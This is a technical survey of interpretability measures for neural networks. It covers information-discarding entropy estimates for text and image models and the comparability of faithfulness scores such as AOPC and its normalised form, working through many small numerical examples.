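The scores compared so far are parts of a network's output, so they have the same unit and scale as that output. Guan and colleagues, who set out the requirements of generality and coherence, proposed measuring how much information about each input word a hidden layer keeps. This is measured in bits for any kind of layer, so a difference of 2 bits between how much one layer and the layer before it discard about a word should mean the same in any network.

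### From mutual information to noise

Entropy, written H, quantifies uncertainty. If a missing word could equally well be any of eight, its entropy is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions would settle it. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing a hidden state S reduces the uncertainty about the input X:

MI(X; S) = H(X) − H(X|S)

Guan and colleagues treat H(X), the uncertainty before seeing the hidden state, as a constant. The remaining uncertainty H(X|S) then shows how much the layer has discarded. It is an average over hidden states, which lets them work on one sentence at a time:

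H(X|S) = ∫ p(s) H(X|s) ds

For a hidden state s, H(X|s) is higher when more inputs could have produced s. Guan and colleagues also assume that the words are independent, so H(X|s) is the sum of the entropies H(Xᵢ|s) for each word i.

Nobody can list every input that leads to a given hidden state of a deep network. They therefore approximate these inputs by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σᵢ to each of the K numbers in word i's embedding. The aim is to add as much noise as possible while the hidden state stays nearly fixed. Gradient descent finds the σᵢ that minimise

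L(σ) = −Σ log σᵢ + (1/(Kλ)) × E‖Φ(x + ε) − s‖² / σ_S²

Here Φ is the part of the network up to the layer in question, ε is the noise, E is the average over the noise, and σ_S² is the variance of the hidden state, estimated by sampling. The first term rewards noise and the second penalises changes in the hidden state, with λ setting the balance. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The final noise level gives the word's entropy:

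H(Xᵢ|s) ≈ K log σᵢ + (K/2) log(2πe)

In their example, "It is very funny!", "It" can take a lot of noise but "funny" can take very little, so the hidden state keeps more information about "funny".

### A layer with two features

Take a layer that computes s = 3x₁ + x₂, where each feature is a single number, so K = 1. The noise changes s by 3ε₁ + ε₂, which has a mean square of 9σ₁² + σ₂². Writing c for λσ_S², the loss is

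L = −log σ₁ − log σ₂ + (9σ₁² + σ₂²)/c

Setting the derivative with respect to σ₁ to zero gives −1/σ₁ + 18σ₁/c = 0, so σ₁² = c/18. The same step for the second feature gives σ₂² = c/2. With c = 0.18, the results are:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 |
| Noise σ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of the mean squared change in s | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Entropy in bits | −1.27 | 0.31 |

The layer discards 1.58 bits more about x₂ than about x₁. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so only differences between values are meaningful.

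The noise is inversely proportional to the weight. More generally, if the noise is small enough for a layer to be roughly linear, the noise is inversely proportional to the size of the layer's gradient. The entropy is then the negative logarithm of that size, plus a constant. This makes the measure much more similar to gradient maps than one would expect from its derivation. The main difference is the division by σ_S², which removes the layer's overall scale.

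### Pixels instead of words

Ma and colleagues adapted the measure to images and called it strict information discarding. Each pixel i has its own noise level σᵢ, and its entropy is log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe). Their main change is in how they make layers comparable. They first add a small, equal amount of noise to every pixel and record how strongly the layer's features f respond. This response, δ_f², then sets the tolerance. In the notation of their 2022 revision, *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, the search for σ has to end with

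E‖f′ − f‖² ≈ β δ_f²

where f′ is the layer's feature for the noisy image and β is the same for every layer. In the two-feature layer, δ_f² is 3² + 1² = 10, and β = 0.018 gives a tolerance of 0.18 and the same noise levels as before. Multiplying everything in the layer by 4 multiplies both sides by 16, so the noise levels do not change.

The revision criticises the original measure for text because Guan and colleagues did not fix the tolerance. Each layer's entropy may therefore refer to a different range of features, which makes comparisons between layers less fair and weakens those in the experiments on text. The two papers share an author, so the criticism is partly a self-correction.

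The two normalisations can also disagree. The curve of a neuron that computes tanh(x₁ + x₂) flattens towards 1, so its slope is 1 where the sum is 0 but only about 0.01 where the sum is 3. Guan and colleagues divide by the same σ_S² in both cases, so at 3 the inputs can take about 100 times as much noise and the neuron appears to discard much more information. Ma and colleagues divide by a response that shrinks along with the slope, so for small noise the two cases get equal scores. Their measure therefore mainly shows how a layer's sensitivity is divided among the pixels and reveals little about how sensitive the layer is overall.

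Their second measure, reconstruction uncertainty, accounts for pixels that a layer ignores but that can still be inferred from other pixels. They train a decoder network to rebuild the image from the layer's features and calculate the entropy of each rebuilt pixel. If a network gives zero weight to one pixel of a white wall, that pixel's strict information discarding is infinite, but its reconstruction uncertainty is low because its neighbours have the same colour. The reverse happens when a layer only adds up all the pixels, because it uses every pixel but none of them can be recovered from the sum.

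### Experiments on text

Guan and colleagues first trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time, to reverse sequences of the letters a, b, c and d, with a test accuracy of 81.21%. After the network had output c and then b, its last hidden layer kept information mainly about those two letters and about a, b and c in the original sequence. That makes sense, because the network had to locate its position in the original sequence to output a next. Heat maps from gradients and from a perturbation method showed the same pattern less clearly, and heat maps from LRP did not show it.

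The next two tests used SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. In a four-layer LSTM, the entropy measure showed information decreasing steadily from layer to layer. The perturbation method showed a similar but noisier pattern, while gradients, LRP and integrated gradients showed no consistent pattern. In a small transformer, stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) left less information in the last layer. At the strongest setting, the layer kept only the word "rare" from a sentence praising a film. At half that strength, it also kept "charm" but still lost "memorable". Guan and colleagues suggest that this loss of information may be why the heavily regularised models were less accurate.

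They then compared four kinds of model on SST-2, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English) and QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing). One was BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, and the other three were trained from scratch.

| Model | SST-2, accuracy | CoLA, Matthews correlation | QQP, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.2% | 0.611 | 91.3% |
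| Transformer | 82.5% | 0.156 | 76.4% |
| LSTM | 84.9% | 0.130 | 86.6% |
| CNN | 82.0% | 0.099 | 81.0% |

BERT discarded words such as "to" and "it" in its early layers and kept the words that carried the sentiment. The LSTM and the CNN (a convolutional network) kept runs of neighbouring words, including irrelevant ones, and the plain transformer kept a few scattered words. During training, the information in the LSTM's layers grew and then shrank, while the information in BERT's layers changed little except in the last ones.

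Guan and colleagues attribute BERT's accuracy partly to its early removal of meaningless words. The comparison cannot establish this, because BERT also differs from the other networks in size and prior training. Most of the evidence consists of heat maps for example sentences and counts of frequent words in 100 sentences from each data set. Readers must judge by eye which map is clearer, and the paper does not quantify how well a map matches what the network does.

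They also tried to find out which aspect of a word a layer keeps. For "unhappiness", they compared the likelihood of the word itself, given the hidden state, with the average likelihood of the words in a category such as negative emotion. A small gap was supposed to mean that the layer used what the words had in common. The gap shrank in later layers of all four models. But under the Gaussian approximation,

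gap = (mean squared distance from "unhappiness" to the category's words) / (2σ²)

The distances are measured between input embeddings, so the layer affects the gap only through σ. When later layers tolerate more noise, the gap must shrink at the same rate for every category. The result therefore repeats the finding that later layers discard more information, and does not show that they rely on categories.

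### Rescaling a network that recognises birds

Ma and colleagues tested coherence more directly. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, to recognise bird species. Then, for every pair of neighbouring layers, they divided the first layer's weights by 4 and multiplied the second's by 4, which leaves the output unchanged (see the earlier section on network structure). The entropy measures stayed the same, while the magnitudes of the gradient maps, class activation maps and Grad-CAM maps changed.

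The rule in the revised paper also multiplies the second layer's biases by 4, which would change the output. The 2019 rule correctly leaves those biases unchanged.

The entropy measures were almost certain to pass this test, because their normalisation cancels any factor that applies to a whole layer. Grad-CAM's failure is harder to explain, because the factor of 4 should also cancel when Grad-CAM multiplies feature maps by their gradients. The reported change may come from how the researchers adapted Grad-CAM to the middle layers.

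The 2022 revision changed strict information discarding to computational information discarding (CID) and added quantitative tests. When the researchers deleted the least important pixels first, the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image network, fell more slowly with CID's ranking than with rankings from gradients, gradient × input, guided backpropagation or LRP. CID's high-scoring pixels also covered more of the bird's bounding box. On VGG-16, CID scored 0.578, Grad-CAM 0.507 and LRP 0.489. On ResNet-50, a deeper network, CID scored 0.493 and Grad-CAM 0.355. The deletion test is evidence of faithfulness, and the box test is mostly evidence of plausibility. Neither test shows that equal entropies in two networks mean the same thing.

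A further test compared CID with robustness, measured as the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Ma and colleagues removed parameters from VGG-16 and recorded both:

| Parameters kept | Change in CID | Smallest change that fools the network |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.00276 |
| 38.0% | −0.003 | 0.00281 |
| 12.8% | −0.005 | 0.00254 |
| 8.0% | −0.033 | 0.00109 |

They conclude that a higher CID usually goes with greater robustness. The evidence is four versions of one network, and the first two run against this trend. It is also unclear whether a higher or lower CID is better. The paper links discarding more information to robustness, but when networks discard less after learning from a larger network, it describes them as preserving more information.

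### The 2019 scorecard

In the table by Guan and colleagues (2019) described earlier, gradient and inversion methods each pass only one of the four criteria. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) includes a shorter version of the table, in which both kinds of method fail on layers, networks and generality. The criterion they passed in the 2019 table must therefore be the one for neurons, which for text means successive positions in the sequence. This fits the experiment with reversed letters, where gradients showed the right pattern.

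| Method | Neurons | Layers | Models | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inversion-based | Yes | No | No | No |
| LRP | No | No | No | No |
| Entropy measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entropy measure's rating in the last column is too favorable. Guan and colleagues mark gradient methods down on generality because they need a differentiable network, but their own measure finds its noise levels by gradient descent through the network. One can define the entropy for a decision tree, but this procedure cannot estimate it. The "No" for gradients on layers is also easier to fix than it looks in the table, since dividing each layer's gradients by their overall size removes the effect of scale.

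Cheng and colleagues also redefined a general metric as one with strong connections to existing mathematical theories. Shapley values, which come from game theory, would easily meet that definition.

### What the estimate inherits from mutual information

Guan and colleagues based their claim of coherence on equitability, the idea that a measure should rate the strength of a relationship without favouring any particular shape, such as a straight line. They cited a 2014 proof by Kinney and Atwal that mutual information is equitable.

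Whether a measure can be equitable depends on the definition of equitability. Reshef and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2011, wanted equally noisy relationships to get equal scores whatever their shape. In 2014, Kinney and Atwal argued that no useful measure can do this, and proposed a self-consistency condition that mutual information satisfies. Murrell and colleagues replied that year that the original definition can be satisfied.

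For neural networks, the dispute matters less than whether the noise-based estimate has the properties of mutual information. Under Kinney and Atwal's condition, reversible changes to either variable, such as halving it, must leave the measure unchanged. Compare two layers:

- Layer A outputs (x₁, x₂).
- Layer B outputs (x₁, x₂/2), and the next layer doubles the second number.

The networks are functionally equivalent, and both layers keep all the information about the input. In layer A, both features get the same noise. In layer B, x₂ gets twice as much noise as x₁, so the layer appears to discard one more bit about x₂ than about x₁. The VGG-16 test rescaled whole layers, so it could not reveal this problem. In a ReLU network, one can rescale any single filter in this way without changing the output.

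Ma and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in an appendix. They describe invertible networks, whose features allow the input to be recovered exactly, as a typical failure case, and note that halving the parameters of half the filters discards no information. They respond that they define discarding by how much a pixel contributes numerically to the features or the output. But a pixel's contribution to the output is the same in layer B as in layer A.

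Treating H(X) as a constant causes another problem for text models, because H(X) depends on the embeddings, which differ between models. Multiplying a model's embeddings by 10 and dividing the first layer's weights by 10 changes nothing in later layers, but allows ten times as much noise. With 256 numbers per word, as in the small transformer, this raises each word's entropy by about 850 bits. H(X) rises by the same amount, so the true mutual information does not change, but the estimate does because it leaves out H(X).

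### Exact layers and independent noise

Mutual information is awkward to apply to a network without randomness. If x₁ and x₂ are continuous, they determine 3x₁ + x₂ to infinitely many decimal places, so the mutual information between the inputs and the sum is infinite. If the inputs are a finite list of sentences and no two produce the same hidden state at any layer, each layer keeps all the information about the inputs, however much it distorts them.

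The entropy estimates are finite only because the researcher allows the features to change by a certain amount. Dividing β by 4 halves every noise level in the two-feature layer and lowers each entropy by one bit, so a single value in bits has no meaning without β. Comparisons may still hold, since Ma and colleagues found that CID rose from block to block of a residual network at each value of β they tried.

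The assumption of independent noise has a larger effect. A layer that outputs (x₁, x₂) keeps both features, while one that outputs x₁ + x₂ keeps only their sum. With Ma and colleagues' normalisation, however, both layers have a noise level of √β for each feature and therefore the same total entropy. The second layer cannot distinguish (1, 3) from (2, 2), because raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. Independent noise almost never moves the features together in this way, so the estimate does not capture the lost information. Under the original derivation, restricting the noise to independent Gaussians can only make the measured entropy too low.

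Reconstruction uncertainty partly fixes this, since a decoder cannot recover two numbers from their sum. But its value also depends on the decoder. Ma and colleagues tried decoders with six and eight blocks and found little difference.

### Information that never reaches the output

A layer can keep information that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose a hidden layer outputs (x₁, x₂) and the final output is x₁. The entropy measure gives both features the same score, while integrated gradients and occlusion correctly give x₂ a score of 0. Guan and colleagues distinguished their measure from scores for a word's numerical contribution to the output. It therefore does not replace an attribution score, even though their experiments compare it with attribution methods.

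In *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) assume that the output changes by at most a constant κ times the change in the layer's features. Noise that barely changes the features then barely changes the output, so high entropy is evidence of little influence, at least for small changes and moderate κ. Later layers may still discard the feature, so low entropy is not evidence of much influence.

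*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures information closer to the output. Its visual tool, DeepNLPVis, estimates how much information passes from a word's hidden state to the prediction. The tool adds noise to the hidden state and averages the resulting change in the prediction score. The sign of the average is supposed to show which class the word supports.

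That sign can be wrong. If the prediction is a linear function of the hidden state, the noise averages out and every word gets 0. Suppose instead that the prediction is a probability with a logit of 2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the logit is 3 and the probability is 0.95. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to h₂ lowers the average probability to 0.93, because the probability can fall further than it can rise. DeepNLPVis would count h₂ as supporting the class, although raising h₂ makes the class less likely. Real networks are more complex, but the sign still needs checking against the effect of removing the word.

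The tool was still useful in practice. An expert examining a BERT model with it noticed that the model treated "dvd" as a negative word. The training data had 39 negative and 14 positive sentences containing "dvd", so the model had learned an accidental association. Another expert compared BERT with an LSTM and found that the LSTM treated "deceptively" as strongly positive, because 35 of the 36 training sentences containing it were positive. Anyone can check these findings by counting the training sentences, so they do not depend on the measure being accurate.

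### Attribution in bits per pixel

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, tied information to the prediction in a different way. They insert a bottleneck into a trained image network, which replaces part of each activation R with noise:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The noise ε has R's usual mean and variance. With λ = 1, the activation passes unchanged, and with λ = 0, only noise passes. For each image, the method searches for the values of λ that let through as little information as possible while the network still predicts the class. The loss is the classification error plus β times the information let through, where β sets the balance between the two.

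For an activation r, measured in standard deviations from its mean, the information in bits is

[ −ln(1 − λ) + ½((1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1) ] / ln 2

At λ = 0.5, a moderate activation of r = 1 carries 0.64 bits, and an unusual one of r = 3 carries 2.08 bits. As λ approaches 1, the number of bits grows without limit, which is again the problem of infinite information in an exact network. The heat map shows the sum of the bits over all feature maps at each position. In one photograph, the monkeys' faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received close to 0.

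The formula treats the activations as independent, so it can overestimate the information but never underestimate it. Regions with 0 bits are therefore guaranteed not to be necessary for the prediction, though Schulz and colleagues note that the original network, without noise, may still use them. In tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with three evaluation metrics, their methods beat all ten baselines in five of six settings.

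The method standardises each feature separately, so rescaling a single filter does not affect it, unlike the measure of Ma and colleagues. But the number of bits still depends on β and the choice of layer. A larger β lets fewer bits through, and at a high enough value the network loses all information and the probability of the correct class falls to 0. Replacing a feature map with two identical copies doubles the count at the same noise level, even though the copy adds no information. Comparing bit counts between two networks therefore requires at least the same β and a comparable layer, and even then duplicated features can inflate one of the counts.

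### Counting knowledge points and interactions

Cheng and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, used the entropies to study knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. They divided each image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches. A patch counts as a knowledge point if its entropy is lower than the average for the background by more than a fixed threshold. These are some of the average counts for networks that Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise birds:

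| Student and training | Points on the bird | Points on the background | Share on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, from scratch | 25.5 | 11.5 | 0.70 |
| VGG-11, imitating VGG-19 | 41.4 | 8.7 | 0.83 |
| AlexNet, from scratch | 24.0 | 5.9 | 0.80 |
| AlexNet, imitating VGG-16 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 0.90 |

Students that imitated a teacher used more of the bird and less of the background. Another hypothesis, that distillation makes networks learn these points faster, had an exception. An AlexNet that imitated another AlexNet took longer to reach its highest count of these points than one trained from scratch, with time measured by how far the weights had moved.

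Subtracting the background's entropy makes scores more comparable across networks, because constants that depend on β largely cancel. But someone must mark the object in each image. Zhang and colleagues hold that this requirement does not harm generality, which they define as a connection to mathematical theory. It does harm generality under the original definition, which requires independence from the task. For example, a network that recognises scenes needs the background, but this metric would penalise it for using the background.

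Later research turned from single features to combinations. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) tracks which interactions, such as the one between the two code words in the previous section, appear or disappear from layer to layer. An interaction calculated from a network's outputs is implementation invariant, so researchers can meaningfully check whether the same group of words matters in two different networks. But comparing how much it matters again requires outputs with the same unit and baseline.

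## Comparing faithfulness scores between models

Researchers often use faithfulness scores to argue that one model is easier to explain than another. For example, they might train a text classifier in a new way, explain its predictions with an established attribution method, and report that comprehensiveness rose from 0.6 to 0.8. The increase shows that the explanations became more faithful only if the score depends on the explanations alone, but the common scores also depend on the model.

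### How the scores are calculated

In these tests, f(x) is usually the probability of the predicted class. If an explanation marks a set R of features as important, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R)

As before, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count in an explanation's favour.

AOPC averages over sets of different sizes. For any order r of the N features,

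AOPC(r) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ f(x) − f(x without the first i features of r) ]

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines comprehensiveness as the AOPC for features ordered from highest to lowest attribution score, and sufficiency as the AOPC for the reverse order.

Infidelity also takes the size of the attribution scores into account. If φ is the list of scores and I is a random change subtracted from the input,

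infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

Here φ·I is the change in output that the scores predict, and the square brackets contain the actual change. If every feature is 0 or 1 and removing a feature sets it to 0, φ·I is the sum of the removed features' scores. Lower infidelity means the scores are more faithful.

Two papers can use the same name for different calculations. The original AOPC counts the unmodified input as an extra step with no change, so an average of 0.75 over four steps becomes 0.60 over five. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) measures changes in log-probability, so a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.1 counts as 2.2 and a fall from 0.9 to 0.001 counts as 6.8. In ordinary probability, these falls are 0.8 and about 0.9.

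### Why the scores disagree about one prediction

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break a faithfulness score into three choices:

- comparisons: which altered inputs to run through the model
- assessment: which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- aggregation: how to combine the assessments into one number

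Comprehensiveness for a single set R makes one comparison, with R removed, and gives a higher score the more the output falls. AOPC scores the fall in the same way but averages over many comparisons. Infidelity penalises the squared gap between the predicted and actual changes in output. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and correlates the fall in output with the sum of the removed features' attribution scores. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published scores in this form.

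They also constructed a model for which three of these scores each rank a different explanation best. It has four features, all equal to 1, and an output of 20. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The output is 1 when only x₁ and x₂ are present, 7 with only x₂ and x₃, 6 with only x₃ and x₄, and 5 with only x₁ and x₄. The infidelity test removes one feature at a time, and the other two tests use each explanation's top two features.

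| Explanation | Attribution scores | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 12, 3, 2, 1 | x₁, x₂ | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| L | 2, 4, 3, 1 | x₂, x₃ | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| M | 2, 1, 4, 3 | x₃, x₄ | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation K exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But x₁ and x₂ alone produce an output of only 1, so K comes last on sufficiency. It also comes last on comprehensiveness, because removing both features still leaves an output of 6.

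Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three scores is a faulty measurement of true faithfulness. A list of important features could mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. The right score therefore depends on what people will use the explanation for.

Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit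 history alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. A notice naming credit history and late payments would also score higher on comprehensiveness, since removing those two factors lowers the log-odds by 7, while removing late payments and inquiries lowers them by 5.5.

Faithfulness scores also often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular scores correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one was often ranked lowest by another. They recommend reporting several scores and how they disagree.

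Scores based only on the order of features also ignore the size of the attribution scores, as *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated for image tests. Adding the same constant to every attribution score leaves the order, and therefore the result, unchanged. For example, attribution scores of (0.2, 0.3) and (10.2, 10.3) get the same comprehensiveness, although at most one pair can match the features' actual contributions. High comprehensiveness is therefore no evidence that attribution scores are the right size, which they must be for comparisons between models.

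The scheme of Shanklin and colleagues preserves how a score ranks explanations of one prediction by one model, but this does not make scores comparable between models. Their conversion may multiply the score by one constant and add another, and both constants can depend on the model and the input. The earlier classifiers with logits 2x₁ + 2x₂ and 4x₁ + 4x₂ make the same decisions. If an explanation overstates every contribution by 10%, its infidelity when removing one feature at a time is 0.2² = 0.04 for the first classifier and 0.4² = 0.16 for the second, which is four times worse for the same relative error.

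### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Using the same unit and scale does not solve the problem. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1 when every feature is 1 and 0 when every feature is 0. The correct attribution scores are the weights, so each model has a perfect explanation. The table shows the total drop in output as features are removed in the order the perfect explanation gives.

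| Features removed | f₁, most important first | f₂, most important first | f₁, least important first | f₂, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | **0.75** | **0.90** | **0.50** | **0.35** |

The first two averages are comprehensiveness and the last two are sufficiency. The model f₂ does better on both scores only because it relies mostly on one feature.

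The way a model combines features matters too. Edin and colleagues' other two models use logical operations, where "or" gives 1 if at least one feature is 1, and "and" gives 1 only if both are:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

In f₃, removing x₁ changes nothing until x₂ is also gone. The order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ gives falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, for an AOPC of 0.6, and no other order does better. In f₄, removing x₁ immediately costs 0.7 and then removing x₃ costs the remaining 0.3, for an AOPC of 0.925. Trying all 24 orders gives these limits:

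| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| f₂ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| f₃ (or) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| f₄ (and) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for f₄ gets higher comprehensiveness than the best possible ranking for f₃.

The lowest attainable infidelity also depends on the model. It is 0 for a linear model but higher for the single term (x₁ or x₂). Removing either feature alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers the output by 1, so perfect predictions would require two attribution scores that are each 0 but sum to 1. If the tester makes each of these three removals equally often, the minimum is 0.11, with a score of 1/3 for each feature.

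### Normalised AOPC

To make the limits equal, Edin and colleagues rescale each AOPC by the lowest and highest values that any order can reach for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This formula is from the paper's algorithm. The equation in the paper's text subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would give results between −1 and 0.

Comprehensiveness becomes (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 1 for the perfect explanation of f₁ and (0.90 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 1 for the perfect explanation of f₂. Sufficiency becomes 0 for both, which is also the best value.

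Normalisation can also reverse the order of two models' scores. Suppose an explanation of each model swaps the two most important features. The falls are then 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for f₁, which average 0.725, and 0.2, 0.9, 1 and 1 for f₂, which average 0.775. f₂ has the higher raw score, but after normalisation f₁ gets 0.90 and f₂ gets 0.77, because ranking a feature with a weight of 0.2 above one with a weight of 0.7 is a worse error than ranking 0.3 above 0.4.

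Finding the exact limits requires trying every order. Twelve words already have 479 million orders, so Edin and colleagues use beam search for longer texts:

1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend each order kept so far by every feature it does not yet contain.
3. Add the new fall in output to each order's running total.
4. Keep only the B orders with the highest totals and repeat until every feature has a place.
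5. Run the search again, keeping the lowest totals, to find the other limit.

A small B can miss the limits when features matter only in combination. In f₃, removing any single feature changes nothing, so all four tie at the first step. A search with B = 1 that happens to keep x₃ will remove x₄ next and end with an AOPC of 0.4 instead of 0.6. The correct ranking would then get a normalised score of 3.7, which at least makes the error detectable. With B = 3, the search always keeps x₁ or x₂ and finds the true limit.

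Edin and colleagues recommend starting with B = 1 and doubling it until the limits change by no more than a chosen amount two rounds in a row.

### What changed for twelve language models

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public language models to see how much the limits vary and how much normalisation changes rankings. The models used four architectures (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2), and each was trained on one of five data sets. Three contained reviews to classify by sentiment (Yelp, IMDB and SST-2), one contained news articles to classify by topic (AG-News), and one contained sentence pairs to classify by whether the first sentence implies the second (SNLI). The eight attribution methods included integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and DecompX, a method for transformers that follows each word's contribution through all the layers.

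In an exhaustive search on 339 short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was typically around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

On longer texts, Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after normalisation. They used Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 again means the same order:

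| Data set | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods. They describe this pattern as consistent across all data sets, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception and comprehensiveness on SST-2 shows almost no difference. Only three of the models were trained on SNLI, and only three on AG-News. In a ranking of three, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33, so the figures for these two data sets are less certain.

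Normalisation cannot reorder attribution methods on a single input, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. It can reorder their averages across inputs, because each input has its own limits. Suppose one method scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two inputs and another scores 0.7 and 0.4. The first has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.55. If the limits are 0 and 1 for the first input but 0.25 and 0.45 for the second, the normalised averages are 0.58 and 0.73, so the second method ranks higher. Edin and colleagues consider normalisation unnecessary for comparing methods on one model, but acknowledge that they ran too few tests to rule out exceptions.

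Normalisation made more difference on short texts. Edin and colleagues suspect that long texts contain many words the model ignores, which push all scores towards the same values. For example, adding 96 irrelevant features to f₁ and f₂ raises their comprehensiveness to 0.990 and 0.996, which shrinks the gap between the models from 0.15 to 0.006.

For a text with N features, ordinary AOPC needs N runs of the model, while beam search needs about BN², where B is the beam size. With 100 words and B = 5, that is 100 runs for ordinary AOPC and 50,000 for beam search. The 50,000 runs took about a minute for a BERT model on one A100 graphics processor, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. A beam size of 5 was enough for most data sets, but AG-News needed 1,000, even though its texts are shorter than Yelp's. Edin and colleagues suggest that the AG-News models may rely on combinations of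 words that have to be removed together, as in f₃, but they did not test this.

Edin and colleagues identified eleven earlier studies that compared raw AOPC between models. Several claimed that a new architecture or training method made models more interpretable. Edin and colleagues did not repeat the experiments, so these claims are now uncertain but not refuted. They recommend normalising AOPC even when two models differ only in their random initialisation.

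Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On long Yelp reviews, DecompX reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same data. All eight methods did worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that the way this model works conflicts with assumptions most attribution methods share, such as that features are independent.

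### What a normalised score leaves out

The gap between 0.75 and 0.44 could have another cause, because normalisation makes only the two limits equal. The scores between them can still depend on the model. In the four small models, the average over all 24 orders is the score that a random ranking can expect:

| Model | Random ranking, AOPC | Random ranking, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.625 | 0.50 |
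| f₂ | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| f₃ (or) | 0.417 | 0.33 |
| f₄ (and) | 0.833 | 0.67 |

A normalised score of 0.6 is much better than chance for f₃ and worse than chance for f₄. The RoBERTa model's 0.44 could therefore partly reflect redundancy between words. Publishing each model's normalised score for random rankings would show how much of the gap redundancy explains.

Good explanations can also get imperfect scores. In f₃ and f₄, the Shapley values are 0.35 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 for x₃ and x₄. Ranking the features in that order gives f₃ a perfect normalised comprehensiveness of 1 but a sufficiency of 0.27 instead of 0. For f₄, the same ranking gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a comprehensiveness of only 0.73. The best order for f₄'s comprehensiveness starts with one feature from each pair, because removing either feature destroys the pair's effect.

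The best order is defined as the one that maximises the score, so someone could submit the result of the search as an explanation and get a perfect 1. Edin and colleagues note the related criticism that such tests are themselves attribution methods and may only measure how similar another method is to them.

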